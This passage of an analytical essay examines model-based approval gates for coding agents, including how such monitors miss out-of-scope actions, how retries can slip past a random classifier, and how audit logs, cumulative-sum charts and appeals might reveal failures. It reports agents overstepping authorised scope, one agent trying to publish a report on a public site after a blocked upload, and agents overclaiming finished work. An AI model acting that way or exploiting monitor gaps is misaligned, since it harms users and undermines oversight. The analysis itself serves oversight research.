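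The approver still allowed some bad actions when it had been given the rule. Codex's approver rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In a run with the scope sentences added, it gave 76 of the 84 bad actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In its written reasons for 15 of those 16, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scope. It allowed these actions despite their low authorisation rating because the damage looked small, which is close to what we would expect from OpenAI's description of Auto-review.

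Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar benefit from spelling out the rules. Beno, whose company makes an approval tool, had models judge 2,643 synthetic agent actions, first with one-sentence rules such as "permanently deletes data", and then with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. All 23 models in this comparison caught more bad actions with the examples, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of rule violations to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

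Both experiments have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the answer key, and the models that wrote Beno's examples worked from the rulebook that governed the labels. The results therefore show how well an approver applies a rule stated completely and correctly, whereas a real user would leave things out.

Clear instructions also affect what the agent proposes. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope sentences included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed a statement of what the user had authorised, and the share of Claude Code runs with an overeager action rose from 0% to 17.1%. They warn that an agent may just be matching its actions to the wording of such a statement, so a good result when the statement is present doesn't show that the agent can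 work out the limits for itself.

Without clear instructions, agents tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on instructions of varying vagueness, with nobody approving their actions. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that the target was shared or in production.

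A model that replaces a human approver may not know what the user meant. The person at a permission prompt is often the user, who knows that by "old artifacts" they meant their own. They may be too tired or distracted to use that knowledge, but a model doesn't have it unless somebody writes it down.

### How 89% and 54% can both be right

Auto mode failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Yang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54% on the same product three months later. The product changed in between, but the tests differed more in what counted as a bad action.

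In Anthropic's study, the command was clearly dangerous, so the approver could recognise it from the text and the session. In AmPermBench, an action is bad if its target isn't on a list that the approver never receives. A command to delete an artifact may look the same whether the artifact belongs to the user or to a colleague. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions counted as bad by a third standard, because an employee objected or someone flagged them later.

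An approver's overall miss rate depends on the mix of bad actions it receives. Suppose it misses 11% of plainly dangerous commands and 54% of out-of-scope ones. It then misses about 15% overall if nine in ten bad actions are plainly dangerous (0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 54%), but about 50% if only one in ten is. None of these tests measures the mix in ordinary use, so neither 11% nor 54% is a good estimate of how often auto mode misses a bad action in a particular company.

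An approver that lacked the rule arguably hasn't erred, but the colleague's files are still gone, and people who rely on the gate may well expect it to protect them. Making the approver more cautious wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then block the acceptable requests that look the same.

*SudoBench* (2026) isolates this difficulty, though it tests agents rather than approvers. It pairs requests that an agent should carry out with requests that it should refuse. Without information about who authorised what, the two requests in a pair look identical to the model. Under these conditions, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They got both right in 5.8%, which could only have been by luck because the inputs were identical.

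### A different pattern of failure

People and models therefore tend to fail in different ways:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Catches fewer bad actions | Catch rate stayed flat in Anthropic's test |
| What misses depend on | Attention, workload, how rare bad actions are | Kind of request, and the rules and facts supplied |
| Across users | Different people miss different things | The same model tends to miss the same things |
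| Change over time | Often gradual | Often sudden, after an update |
| Same request twice | Verdict may change with attention or memory | Verdict may change by chance |

A classifier that catches clearly dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout a session may still get worse at catching ones that are harder to judge. Later in the session, the user has approved more actions, and the classifier might mistake any of those approvals for permission to do something else.

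Because a model's misses depend on the kind of request, an overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an approver misses 80% of bad job cancellations but 5% of other bad actions. If cancellations make up 2% of the bad actions, the overall miss rate is 6.5%. A person can have a weakness like this too, but a model has the same weakness wherever it is installed. Anthropic lets customers change what the classifier trusts and blocks, but the part of the prompt that explains how to read a user's consent is "the same for everyone".

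Suppose 1,000 users each receive the same misleading request. If a different person reviews each one and people fall for it 20% of the time, about 200 bad actions go through. The other 800 reviewers block the request, and some of them may warn the rest. If one model reviews them all and consistently misjudges this request, nearly all 1,000 may go through. The model could still have the lower miss rate over a year if it blocks nearly every other kind of bad action. But there would be few rejections of this request to alert anyone that the approvals were wrong.

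An update can improve a model approver overall and still make it miss some attacks it used to catch. In 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but Anthropic acknowledged that it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Where the review happens on Anthropic's servers, users might get a change like this without installing anything.

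There is also evidence on updates from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from a single company. In all five, the newer model marked systematically more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Approving actions is a different task, and auto mode doesn't score them on such a scale. But an approver also needs a threshold for what to allow, and a new model may apply a different one even if nobody changes the written policy.

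A model's verdicts can vary even when the model hasn't been updated. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 bad actions to Claude Code's default classifier three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but turning off this randomness doesn't remove all the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models compared answers repeatedly with the randomness setting at zero. They still changed their verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time, probably because of small differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

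This variation matters when an agent can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks a borderline command 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. It would block three attempts in a row with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so the command would get through within three tries about 78% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because the agent may change the command and the classifier may receive the earlier attempts as context. A person who had just refused the same command would probably remember it.

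## What the verdict log reveals

Software can record every request that a model approver receives and every answer it gives. Codex can export a log of users' prompts, approval decisions, command results and blocked network connections, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). The blog post *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists the fields in each review, which are a status and, optionally, a risk level, a rating of the user's authorisation and a written rationale. A human reviewer's log may have similar entries, but they don't always mean the same thing.

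### The approval rate

A person who starts approving everything has probably stopped reading, so it is natural to look for the same change in a model. How much the approval rate changes depends on how rare bad requests are. Call the share of bad requests *p*, the false-block rate *f* and the miss rate *m*. The approval rate *A* is then:

A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm

The first term is the acceptable requests that the approver allows, and the second is the bad ones that it misses.

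Suppose that 0.5% of requests are bad and that the approver blocks 0.4% of acceptable ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are bad, and the approver wrongly blocks about 40 of the other 9,950. If it misses 10% of the bad requests, it also blocks 45 of those, for a total of about 85 blocks. If it starts to miss every bad request, only the 40 or so wrongful blocks remain, and the approval rate rises only from about 99.15% to 99.6%.

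If a model handles 10,000 requests a day, its log could reveal this failure within a day, because a working model would be expected to block 85 requests and chance seldom shifts that count by more than about 20. A person who handles 50 requests a day needs 200 working days to review as many. That person would block nothing on about 65% of days when working properly and on about 82% of days after ceasing to catch anything bad, so a single day without blocks is weak evidence of failure. A reviewer who approves everything is easier to spot, because a working reviewer with these rates would have only about a 1.4% chance of going ten days without a block.

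Partial failures are harder to see, even in a model's log. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, there are ten fewer blocks per 10,000 requests, but a rise in the false-block rate from 0.4% to 0.5% would offset that drop. A day when nobody proposes anything bad and a day when the approver misses everything both produce about 40 blocks.

### OpenAI's 713 approvals

In the illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 requests reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Many different miss rates are compatible with these figures:

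| Bad requests among the 720 | Bad requests blocked | False blocks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | None to miss |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 36 | 7 | 0 | 81% |

The 99% approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks work. As with a human reviewer, it can't have caught more bad requests than the seven it rejected. If 20 of the 720 requests were bad, it approved at least 13 of them.

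Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it blocked about 0.9% of them. At that rate, we would expect six or seven false blocks among 720 acceptable requests, which is enough to account for every denial in the snapshot. Either hardly any of the 720 were bad, or the reviewer missed most of the bad ones.

Auto mode's classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 acceptable actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the classifier could produce the Gusto figure without stopping any bad actions.

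### Charting a fall in blocks

A fall that is too small to notice on one day may become clear over several. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 to catch such changes in factory inspection. The observer updates a running total *S* each day:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here *x* is the day's shortfall, the expected number of blocks minus the actual number. The allowance *k* stops small chance shortfalls from adding up, and observers usually set it to half the fall they want to detect. When *S* reaches a chosen threshold, the chart raises an alarm.

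Take the approver with 10,000 requests and 85 expected blocks a day. After day 4, an update raises its miss rate from 10% to 50%, which lowers the expected blocks to 65. The observer uses an allowance of 10 and a threshold of 20:

| Day | Blocks | Shortfall *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 91 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 68 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 66 | 19 | 16 |
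| 7 | 63 | 22 | 28 |

The low count on day 2 adds a little to *S*, but the next day's count clears it. After the update the shortfalls accumulate, and the alarm comes on day 7. By then the approver has missed about 75 bad requests in three days, instead of the usual 15. If the miss rate had risen only to 30%, the alarm would have taken about twelve days on average. A person reviewing 50 requests a day would need 200 working days to fill each row of the table.

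A threshold of 10 would have raised the alarm a day sooner. But by a standard approximation, it would give a false alarm about every two months, compared with about every two years for a threshold of 20. Both estimates assume that blocks vary only by chance. Blocks actually come in clusters, because an agent may retry a blocked action, so false alarms would be more frequent.

A true alarm shows only that the number of blocks has fallen. An update that halved the false-block rate to 0.2% would also lower that number from 85 to 65, so the chart would signal this improvement the same way it signals a fivefold rise in misses.

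A change in the mix of requests can also set off the alarm. Suppose that 2,000 of the daily requests are deployments, which the approver blocks 3% of the time, and that it blocks 25 of the other 8,000. During a release freeze, deployments drop to 1,000 and other requests rise to 9,000. The expected number of blocks falls from 85 to about 58 although the approver hasn't changed, and the alarm goes off on the second day. The observer can avoid this by charting each kind of request separately or by calculating the expected blocks from each day's mix. Neither method helps if a better agent proposes fewer bad deployments, because blocks then fall within one kind of request.

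### Time taken

The 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna was revealing because a doctor needs longer than that to read a file. A model's time depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes and on how busy the servers are. Auto mode's fast stage writes one word, so a hard request takes about as long as an easy one of the same length. A slower verdict usually means that the request went on to the reasoning stage, and the software can record that step directly.

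Review time is still useful for finding technical faults. OpenAI designed Codex to report timeouts separately from denials and to inform the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. If a log counted timeouts as blocks, an overloaded approver would look strict.

Development notes preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's code, describe an early reviewer that used GPT-5.4 when it was available and the main agent's model otherwise. A sudden change in speed might reveal such a switch, but logging which model answered is safer.

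### Confidence

An unsure person may hesitate or ask a colleague. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to words, the confidence it states when asked, and its behaviour. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and it can be well calibrated on one of these signs but badly calibrated on another.

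Most of the evidence comes from model judges, which grade or compare other models' answers. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one and to state their confidence. GPT-4o was right about half the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 39 percentage points. The gap was 45 points when they measured its confidence from word probabilities and 47 when they measured it from repeated answers.

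Newer models have less room for overconfidence on this test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 judged 96% of the pairs correctly, under a scoring method that gave GPT-4o 67%. A model that is right 96% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than about four percentage points on average.

An approver, though, can be well calibrated on average and still miss every bad request. The approver that missed all 50 bad requests among 10,000 requests still gave the right verdict 99.1% of the time. If it had stated 99% confidence in every verdict, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

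A company can adjust a model's stated confidence to match its past accuracy. But according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies had not tested whether an adjustment fitted to one task works on another.

Some changes in a reviewer show up in its risk scores but not in its verdicts. The early Codex reviewer approved a request only if its risk score was below 80. If an update lowered the scores of dangerous deletions from around 95 to around 82, the reviewer would still block them all, but anyone with the scores could see how close it had come to allowing them.

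### Reasons that sound right

A tired person often writes a reason that would fit any case, but a model can write a specific, fluent reason for every request, so a well-written reason doesn't show that the model reviewed the request carefully. In auto mode, most approvals have no written reason, because the fast stage approves more than 90% of acceptable actions with a single word.

When the log includes a reason, that reason may leave out what affected the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two texts with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first text by 71 percentage points, but the model never mentioned the dates in its reasons. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points on factual answers, and it never mentioned the dates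 either.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards isn't much better. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted sentences in three models' reasoning before they answered. One sentence gave hatred of humans as a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The models usually followed planted reasons of this kind, but when asked about the omission, they gave the real reason in only 1% to 18% of cases and often invented a more respectable one. With milder planted reasons, one model acknowledged the influence 71% of the time.

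The same experiment suggests that reasoning written before a verdict is better evidence than an explanation requested later, since the planted sentences did change the answers. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that making models quote their evidence before scoring also made their verdicts more stable. Five small models compared summaries under false labels and then learned the true ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time under the ordinary procedure, but only 5% to 22% when they had to quote first.

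These experiments used older or smaller models, but newer ones also give reasons that don't match their behaviour. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would inspect a safety report before launching a system. When the models chose to inspect, they nearly always justified it by weighing expected gains and losses, so the probability of a problem should have mattered. Yet raising that probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Raising the problem's severity from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%.

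A model's stated reason can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model received. Rastogi tested small models' stated reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). When a model rejected an option because its description lacked a fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were wrong, because the description already contained the fact.

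If an approver writes that the user asked for a deletion, an observer can check by looking for the request in the user's messages. But an approver can quote the user accurately and still reach a bad verdict, as when auto mode's classifier took "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push.

### What the approver looked at

Someone investigating a human approval can ask whether the reviewer opened the file. That question doesn't help with auto mode, because its software gives the classifier the same types of material every time. Recording what the input left out, such as an earlier instruction from the user, is more useful.

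Codex's reviewer is more like a person in this respect because it can look things up. Tafveez's results suggest that this matters. Opus 4.8 inspected the safety report in 96% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. When a report called for stopping the launch, the four models stopped it 88% to 100% of the time. In another set of cases, chosen partly because the models had tended not to inspect, GPT-5.5 always inspected the report when there was no penalty, but did so only 33% of the time when the penalty was 60 points and a successful launch earned 100.

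These models were making their own launch decisions, not approving another agent's actions. Still, a sharp drop in an approver's lookups on risky requests would be worth investigating. The software should count the lookups rather than rely on the model's account of its work, which can be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 774 cases in which agents left work incomplete, and in some of them the agent had reported covering everything.

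### Asking again

An observer can replay a recorded request unchanged and compare the verdicts. This hardly works with people, who may remember the case. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same answers ten times with randomness turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 0.13% of the time on one test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5% to 10% of the time across the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so most of its variation came from a small group of close calls.

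Mixed verdicts on one request also prove that at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the same logic to disagreements between judges, and points out that agreement doesn't prove that any judge is right. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave highly consistent verdicts while clearly favouring answers because of their position on the page.

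Too few replays can make an approver look more consistent than it is. In the study of overclaiming, Claude Opus 4.8 classified each of the 774 reports eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them. But a model that blocks a request 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of allowing it in all eight replays.

### When the stages disagree

With a two-stage approver, the software can log each request that the fast stage flagged and the reasoning stage then allowed. When a human reviewer reconsiders a decision, there is usually no record of it.

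At the error rates Anthropic published in March, if 50 of 10,000 requests are bad, the fast stage flags about 893 requests and the reasoning stage releases about 811 of those. Only five of the 811 are bad, so a disagreement between the stages is weak evidence that any particular approval was wrong. But the approver misses only eight or nine bad requests in total, so about 60% of its misses are among the released requests, which make up 8% of approvals. A released request is about 18 times as likely to be bad as one the fast stage allowed. These estimates are rough because the miss rates come from only 52 actions.

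Flags are also about eleven times as common as final blocks, so a change in flags shows up sooner. A 10% fall in flags would mean 89 fewer a day, about three times the usual chance variation. A 10% fall in final blocks would mean eight fewer a day, less than the usual variation. If flags hold steady but releases increase, the change is probably in the reasoning stage.

### Before and after an update

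A model update has an exact date, unlike the start of a tired person's decline, so verdicts from before and after it can be compared. If blocks fall from 85 to 65 a day after an update, the weekly total drops from 595 to 455, a difference more than four times what chance usually produces. The mix of requests may have changed in the same week, so it's better to give the new version to a random half of users and compare the two halves over the same days.

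Replaying the same requests through both versions of the approver rules out different requests as the cause of different verdicts. Suppose the old version changes 20 of 1,000 verdicts when run twice, and the new version differs from it on 90. The update has clearly changed how the approver judges, but someone still has to work out which verdicts are right.

The observer also has to run the old version while it is still available. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google's platform retired the older one during the study. Results can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison with Codex in August, using versions from mid-July, it noted that OpenAI had released a new Auto-review the week before.

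### A blind spot that never changes

Suppose an approver has always treated "cancel my job" as permission to cancel whichever job has the most similar name. Its approval rate for these requests is the same before and after each update. It reports high confidence and a plausible reason, the fast stage never flags the requests, and every replay produces another approval. Among twenty human reviewers, one who never blocked a doubtful cancellation might stand out, but a company that uses one model everywhere has no such comparison in its log.

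The cumulative-sum chart doesn't help either, because its baseline comes from the approver's own past. That baseline, 85 blocks a day, already reflects five daily misses. If all five are job cancellations, they look the same in the log as the 9,910 acceptable requests the approver allowed that day.

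## Complaints, appeals and later harm

A colleague will notice if an agent wrongly cancels their job, even if the approver's log looks normal. But people are more likely to report an approver for blocking an acceptable action than for allowing a bad one. The requester knows when an action is blocked and can complain at once. When the approver allows a bad action, the requester usually gets what they wanted, and the harm may fall weeks later on someone who never learns that an approval gate was involved.

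### Why complaints favour leniency

Suppose an approver handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 50 are bad. It misses five of those and wrongly blocks 40 acceptable requests. Users complain about half of the false blocks, and 2% of misses cause harm that someone traces back to the approval. The approver's owner then loosens its rules, which halves the false blocks but triples the misses. Over ten days, the owner would expect:

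| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 400 | 200 |
| Complaints about false blocks | 200 | 100 |
| Misses | 50 | 150 |
| Reports of harm | 1 | 3 |

The total number of complaints and reports falls from 201 to 103, so an owner who judges by the total will think the change worked and may loosen the rules again. Giving reports of harm more weight would help, but the right weight depends on how many misses go unreported, which the owner can't learn from the reports.

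Human approvers face pressure from their colleagues to approve work quickly. A programmer waiting for approval knows who is holding up the work, can argue with that person, and can ask a more lenient reviewer next time. Nobody complains that a review was too quick unless something breaks.

Some owners tighten the rules without waiting for harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a platform engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A single serious miss can also outweigh hundreds of complaints if it happens to someone the owner listens to.

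### What changes with a model

When someone complains about a careless human reviewer, a manager can check that reviewer's other decisions. But if a model approves a bad command, the user may blame the agent that ran it and never think of the approver.

The same model may also make the same mistake for many customers, none of whom sees the pattern. Suppose a blind spot causes one bad approval at each of 1,000 companies, and 2% of these lead to a report. Then 980 companies receive no report, and the other 20 each see what looks like an isolated accident. If all 20 reports reach the model's vendor, the common cause should be fairly easy to find. Twenty reports about different human reviewers would probably have less in common. Complaints can therefore reveal more about a model than about human reviewers, but only if someone collects them in one place.

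A blocked agent doesn't complain the way a blocked person does. In auto mode it usually tries another way, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. A user may notice only that a task took longer or came out slightly worse, and never learn that the approver wrongly blocked something. Fewer complaints mean less pressure to make the approver lenient, but they also hide false blocks, which people would normally have reported.

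The agent's alternative can also be worse than its original plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it, but otherwise the user might have seen only a finished task.

Praise from users has the same bias as their complaints. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck, "We can see that auto mode blocks at the right time". Users can judge the blocks they see, but they have much less reason to look at the approvals.

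### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS to process benefit claims and accuse people of fraud. MiDAS was conventional software, not a language model, and until August 2015 it issued many accusations without human review. A miss in this case was a false accusation, and as with Cigna's denials, the person harmed had a strong reason to object.

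Judges hearing the appeals soon identified a fault. In April 2014, a judge threw out an accusation against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. That July, another judge wrote that MiDAS couldn't read the information the agency had gathered. These rulings gave the agency the evidence it needed, but it didn't act on them, and the automatic accusations continued for more than 15 months after the Kester decision.

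Most of the accused never appealed. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent many notices to old addresses, because some cases went back to 2007. People had 30 days to appeal, even if they never received the notice, and most could not afford a lawyer. The penalty was four times the benefits in question. Terri Sims, who had collected $6,800, faced a demand for $27,000. She did appeal, but her case joined a backlog that stood at nearly 30,000 cases that spring, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

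The state later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together with FOX 17's figures for appealed cases that agency staff took back from the judges, they allow an unusual comparison:

| | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
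| Appealed | 7,328 | 92% |
| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, investigator also involved | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversal rate across all cases without an appeal was about 70%, or some 44,000 wrong findings. The 92% rate among appealed cases would have been a fair estimate for decisions the computer made alone, but too high for those an investigator had also handled. The lower rate for cases with an investigator doesn't prove that investigators prevented errors, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

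The final review counted 4,955 cases resolved through appeals, about 7% of the total. The true share may be higher, because the agency withdrew about 8,500 appealed cases from the judges in 2015 and may not have included them all in this count. If it left all of them out, the share would be about 18%.

The 93% error rate often attributed to MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. In most of the final review's reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the person owed nothing.

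Many of the errors arose because the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and used the average as proof that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This method accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals, or nearly 5,000 false findings, in an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Each accused person could see only their own case. The practice ended after the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

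Hardly anyone complains about receiving money by mistake. Gregory Saltzman failed to register for work, as required to qualify, but the agency kept paying him until February 2014. The mistake was discovered when the agency accused him of fraud, a charge that a judge threw out. Years later, a state audit found that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022 (WKAR, *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023).

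An audit had also helped create the demand for MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that Michigan's auditor had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. The agency was under pressure to be stricter, and the people a stricter system would wrongly accuse had little ability to contest the accusations. About 3,000 of them waited nearly nine years for a share of a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024.

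### Appeals against social media platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decisions about posts and accounts by complaining to the platform and then going to an independent dispute body. If keeping a post online is the action, removing an acceptable post is a false block and leaving up one that breaks the rules is a miss.

The law produces far more data about removals than about misses. A platform must file a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or account, but not when it wrongly leaves a post alone. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million of these statements in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

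Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) quotes the official template, which requires "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. A platform can't calculate recall from the removed posts alone, because it also needs to know how many rule-breaking posts the system missed.

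Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, tabulated the platforms' reports for the same half-year. Among the large services that disclosed outcomes, including shops as well as social media, users won 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, at least in part. Maynard calls this reversal rate the closest thing the law offers to a "self-graded error rate". But it could be a long way from the real error rate. Consider two platforms that each make 1,000 decisions:

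| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 395 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 15 | 15 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 23 | 23 |
| Reversal rate, if every appeal is decided correctly | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Actual error rate | 5% | 39.5% |

On platform A, 30% of people who receive a wrong decision appeal, compared with 2.4% of those who receive a correct one. On platform B, everyone is equally likely to appeal. Someone who sees only the appeals can't tell the two platforms apart.

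TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed its original decision in 46.2% of them. Trujillo and colleagues counted 169 million TikTok statements of reasons in the same period, so there was roughly one complaint for every eleven restrictions. The reversals amount to about 4% of the restrictions. That would be TikTok's error rate only if everyone with a good case had complained and TikTok had decided every complaint correctly. YouTube had a higher rate of complaints, about one for every seven restrictions, but reversed only 9.6% of the decisions complained about. It also suspended users 1.5 million times for clearly unfounded complaints, which suggests that many people there appeal with little to lose. These ratios are approximate, because some complaints come from people who had reported someone else's post, and Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies in the platforms' data.

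Reversal rates also depend on who decides the appeal. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) reports that the campaign group HateAid found that 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. The platforms may have made fewer mistakes in 2025 or become less willing to admit them.

Independent bodies may be less inclined to defend the original decision, but their figures can also be misleading. Appeals Centre Europe decided about 10,300 disputes in the year to March 2026 and found for the user in 88% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). But in 7,378 of these, the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. When the Centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that independent bodies decided in late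 2025, but that figure may also include many defaults.

The Centre also hears from people who want a harmful post taken down. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases it reviewed about posts left up and 52% of those about removals. So people do complain about misses when they can see them and have somewhere to complain. But unlike a post, a command that an agent runs on a company's server usually isn't public. Even for posts, the process is slow, and the Centre took 65 days on average to decide.

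### Waiting for harm

If nobody complains about a miss, its consequences may still come to light. The expected number of harm reports a day is:

reports = *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of requests a day, *p* the share that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *c* the chance that a miss leads to harm that someone traces to the approval. With 10,000 requests a day, 0.5% of them bad, a 10% miss rate and a 2% chance that a miss leads to traced harm, one report arrives every ten days on average. If an update raises the miss rate to 50%, one arrives every two days.

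After ten days, the owner would expect five reports instead of one. Chance alone would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so this is good evidence of a change. But by then the approver has let through about 250 bad actions, and the wait is longer if the harm takes time to appear. A cumulative-sum chart of daily blocks could detect a rise like this in about three days, but unlike harm reports, it also reacts when the approver only makes fewer false blocks. At 50 requests a day, a human approver with the original 10% miss rate would produce one report every 2,000 working days, too few to reveal a change.

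A rise in harm can have causes other than failing review. Agents may propose more bad actions, or someone may have removed a backup that used to make deletions harmless. Comparing the harm under two approvers is even harder, because they rarely review the same requests.

### Meta's low incident rate

Adams and colleagues reported that RADAR, Meta's automatic code-review pipeline, had reviewed 535,290 changes. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes. RADAR-reviewed changes also caused production incidents (problems in a live service) at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

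Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people. A separate model first scores each change for its risk of causing an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify for automatic review. Changes from many AI tools must be among the safest 20%, though the limit for some trusted sources is 50%. Meta also excludes certain sensitive code, and an AI coding procedure must have gone 60 days without causing an incident before its changes can qualify.

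Selection like this can produce a large difference in incident rates even if review does nothing. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes that cause 100 incidents, and review catches no problems. The riskiest 10,000 changes cause 60 incidents and the other 90,000 cause 40. If people approved all of the riskier group and a model approved all of the safer group, the people's incident rate would be more than 13 times the model's. With stricter selection, the gap could be larger.

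Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't a causal estimate, since Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They also point out that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or undo a harmless change as a precaution. Somebody has to notice a fault before recording an incident or undoing the change that caused it, and this may take longer if no colleague has read the code.

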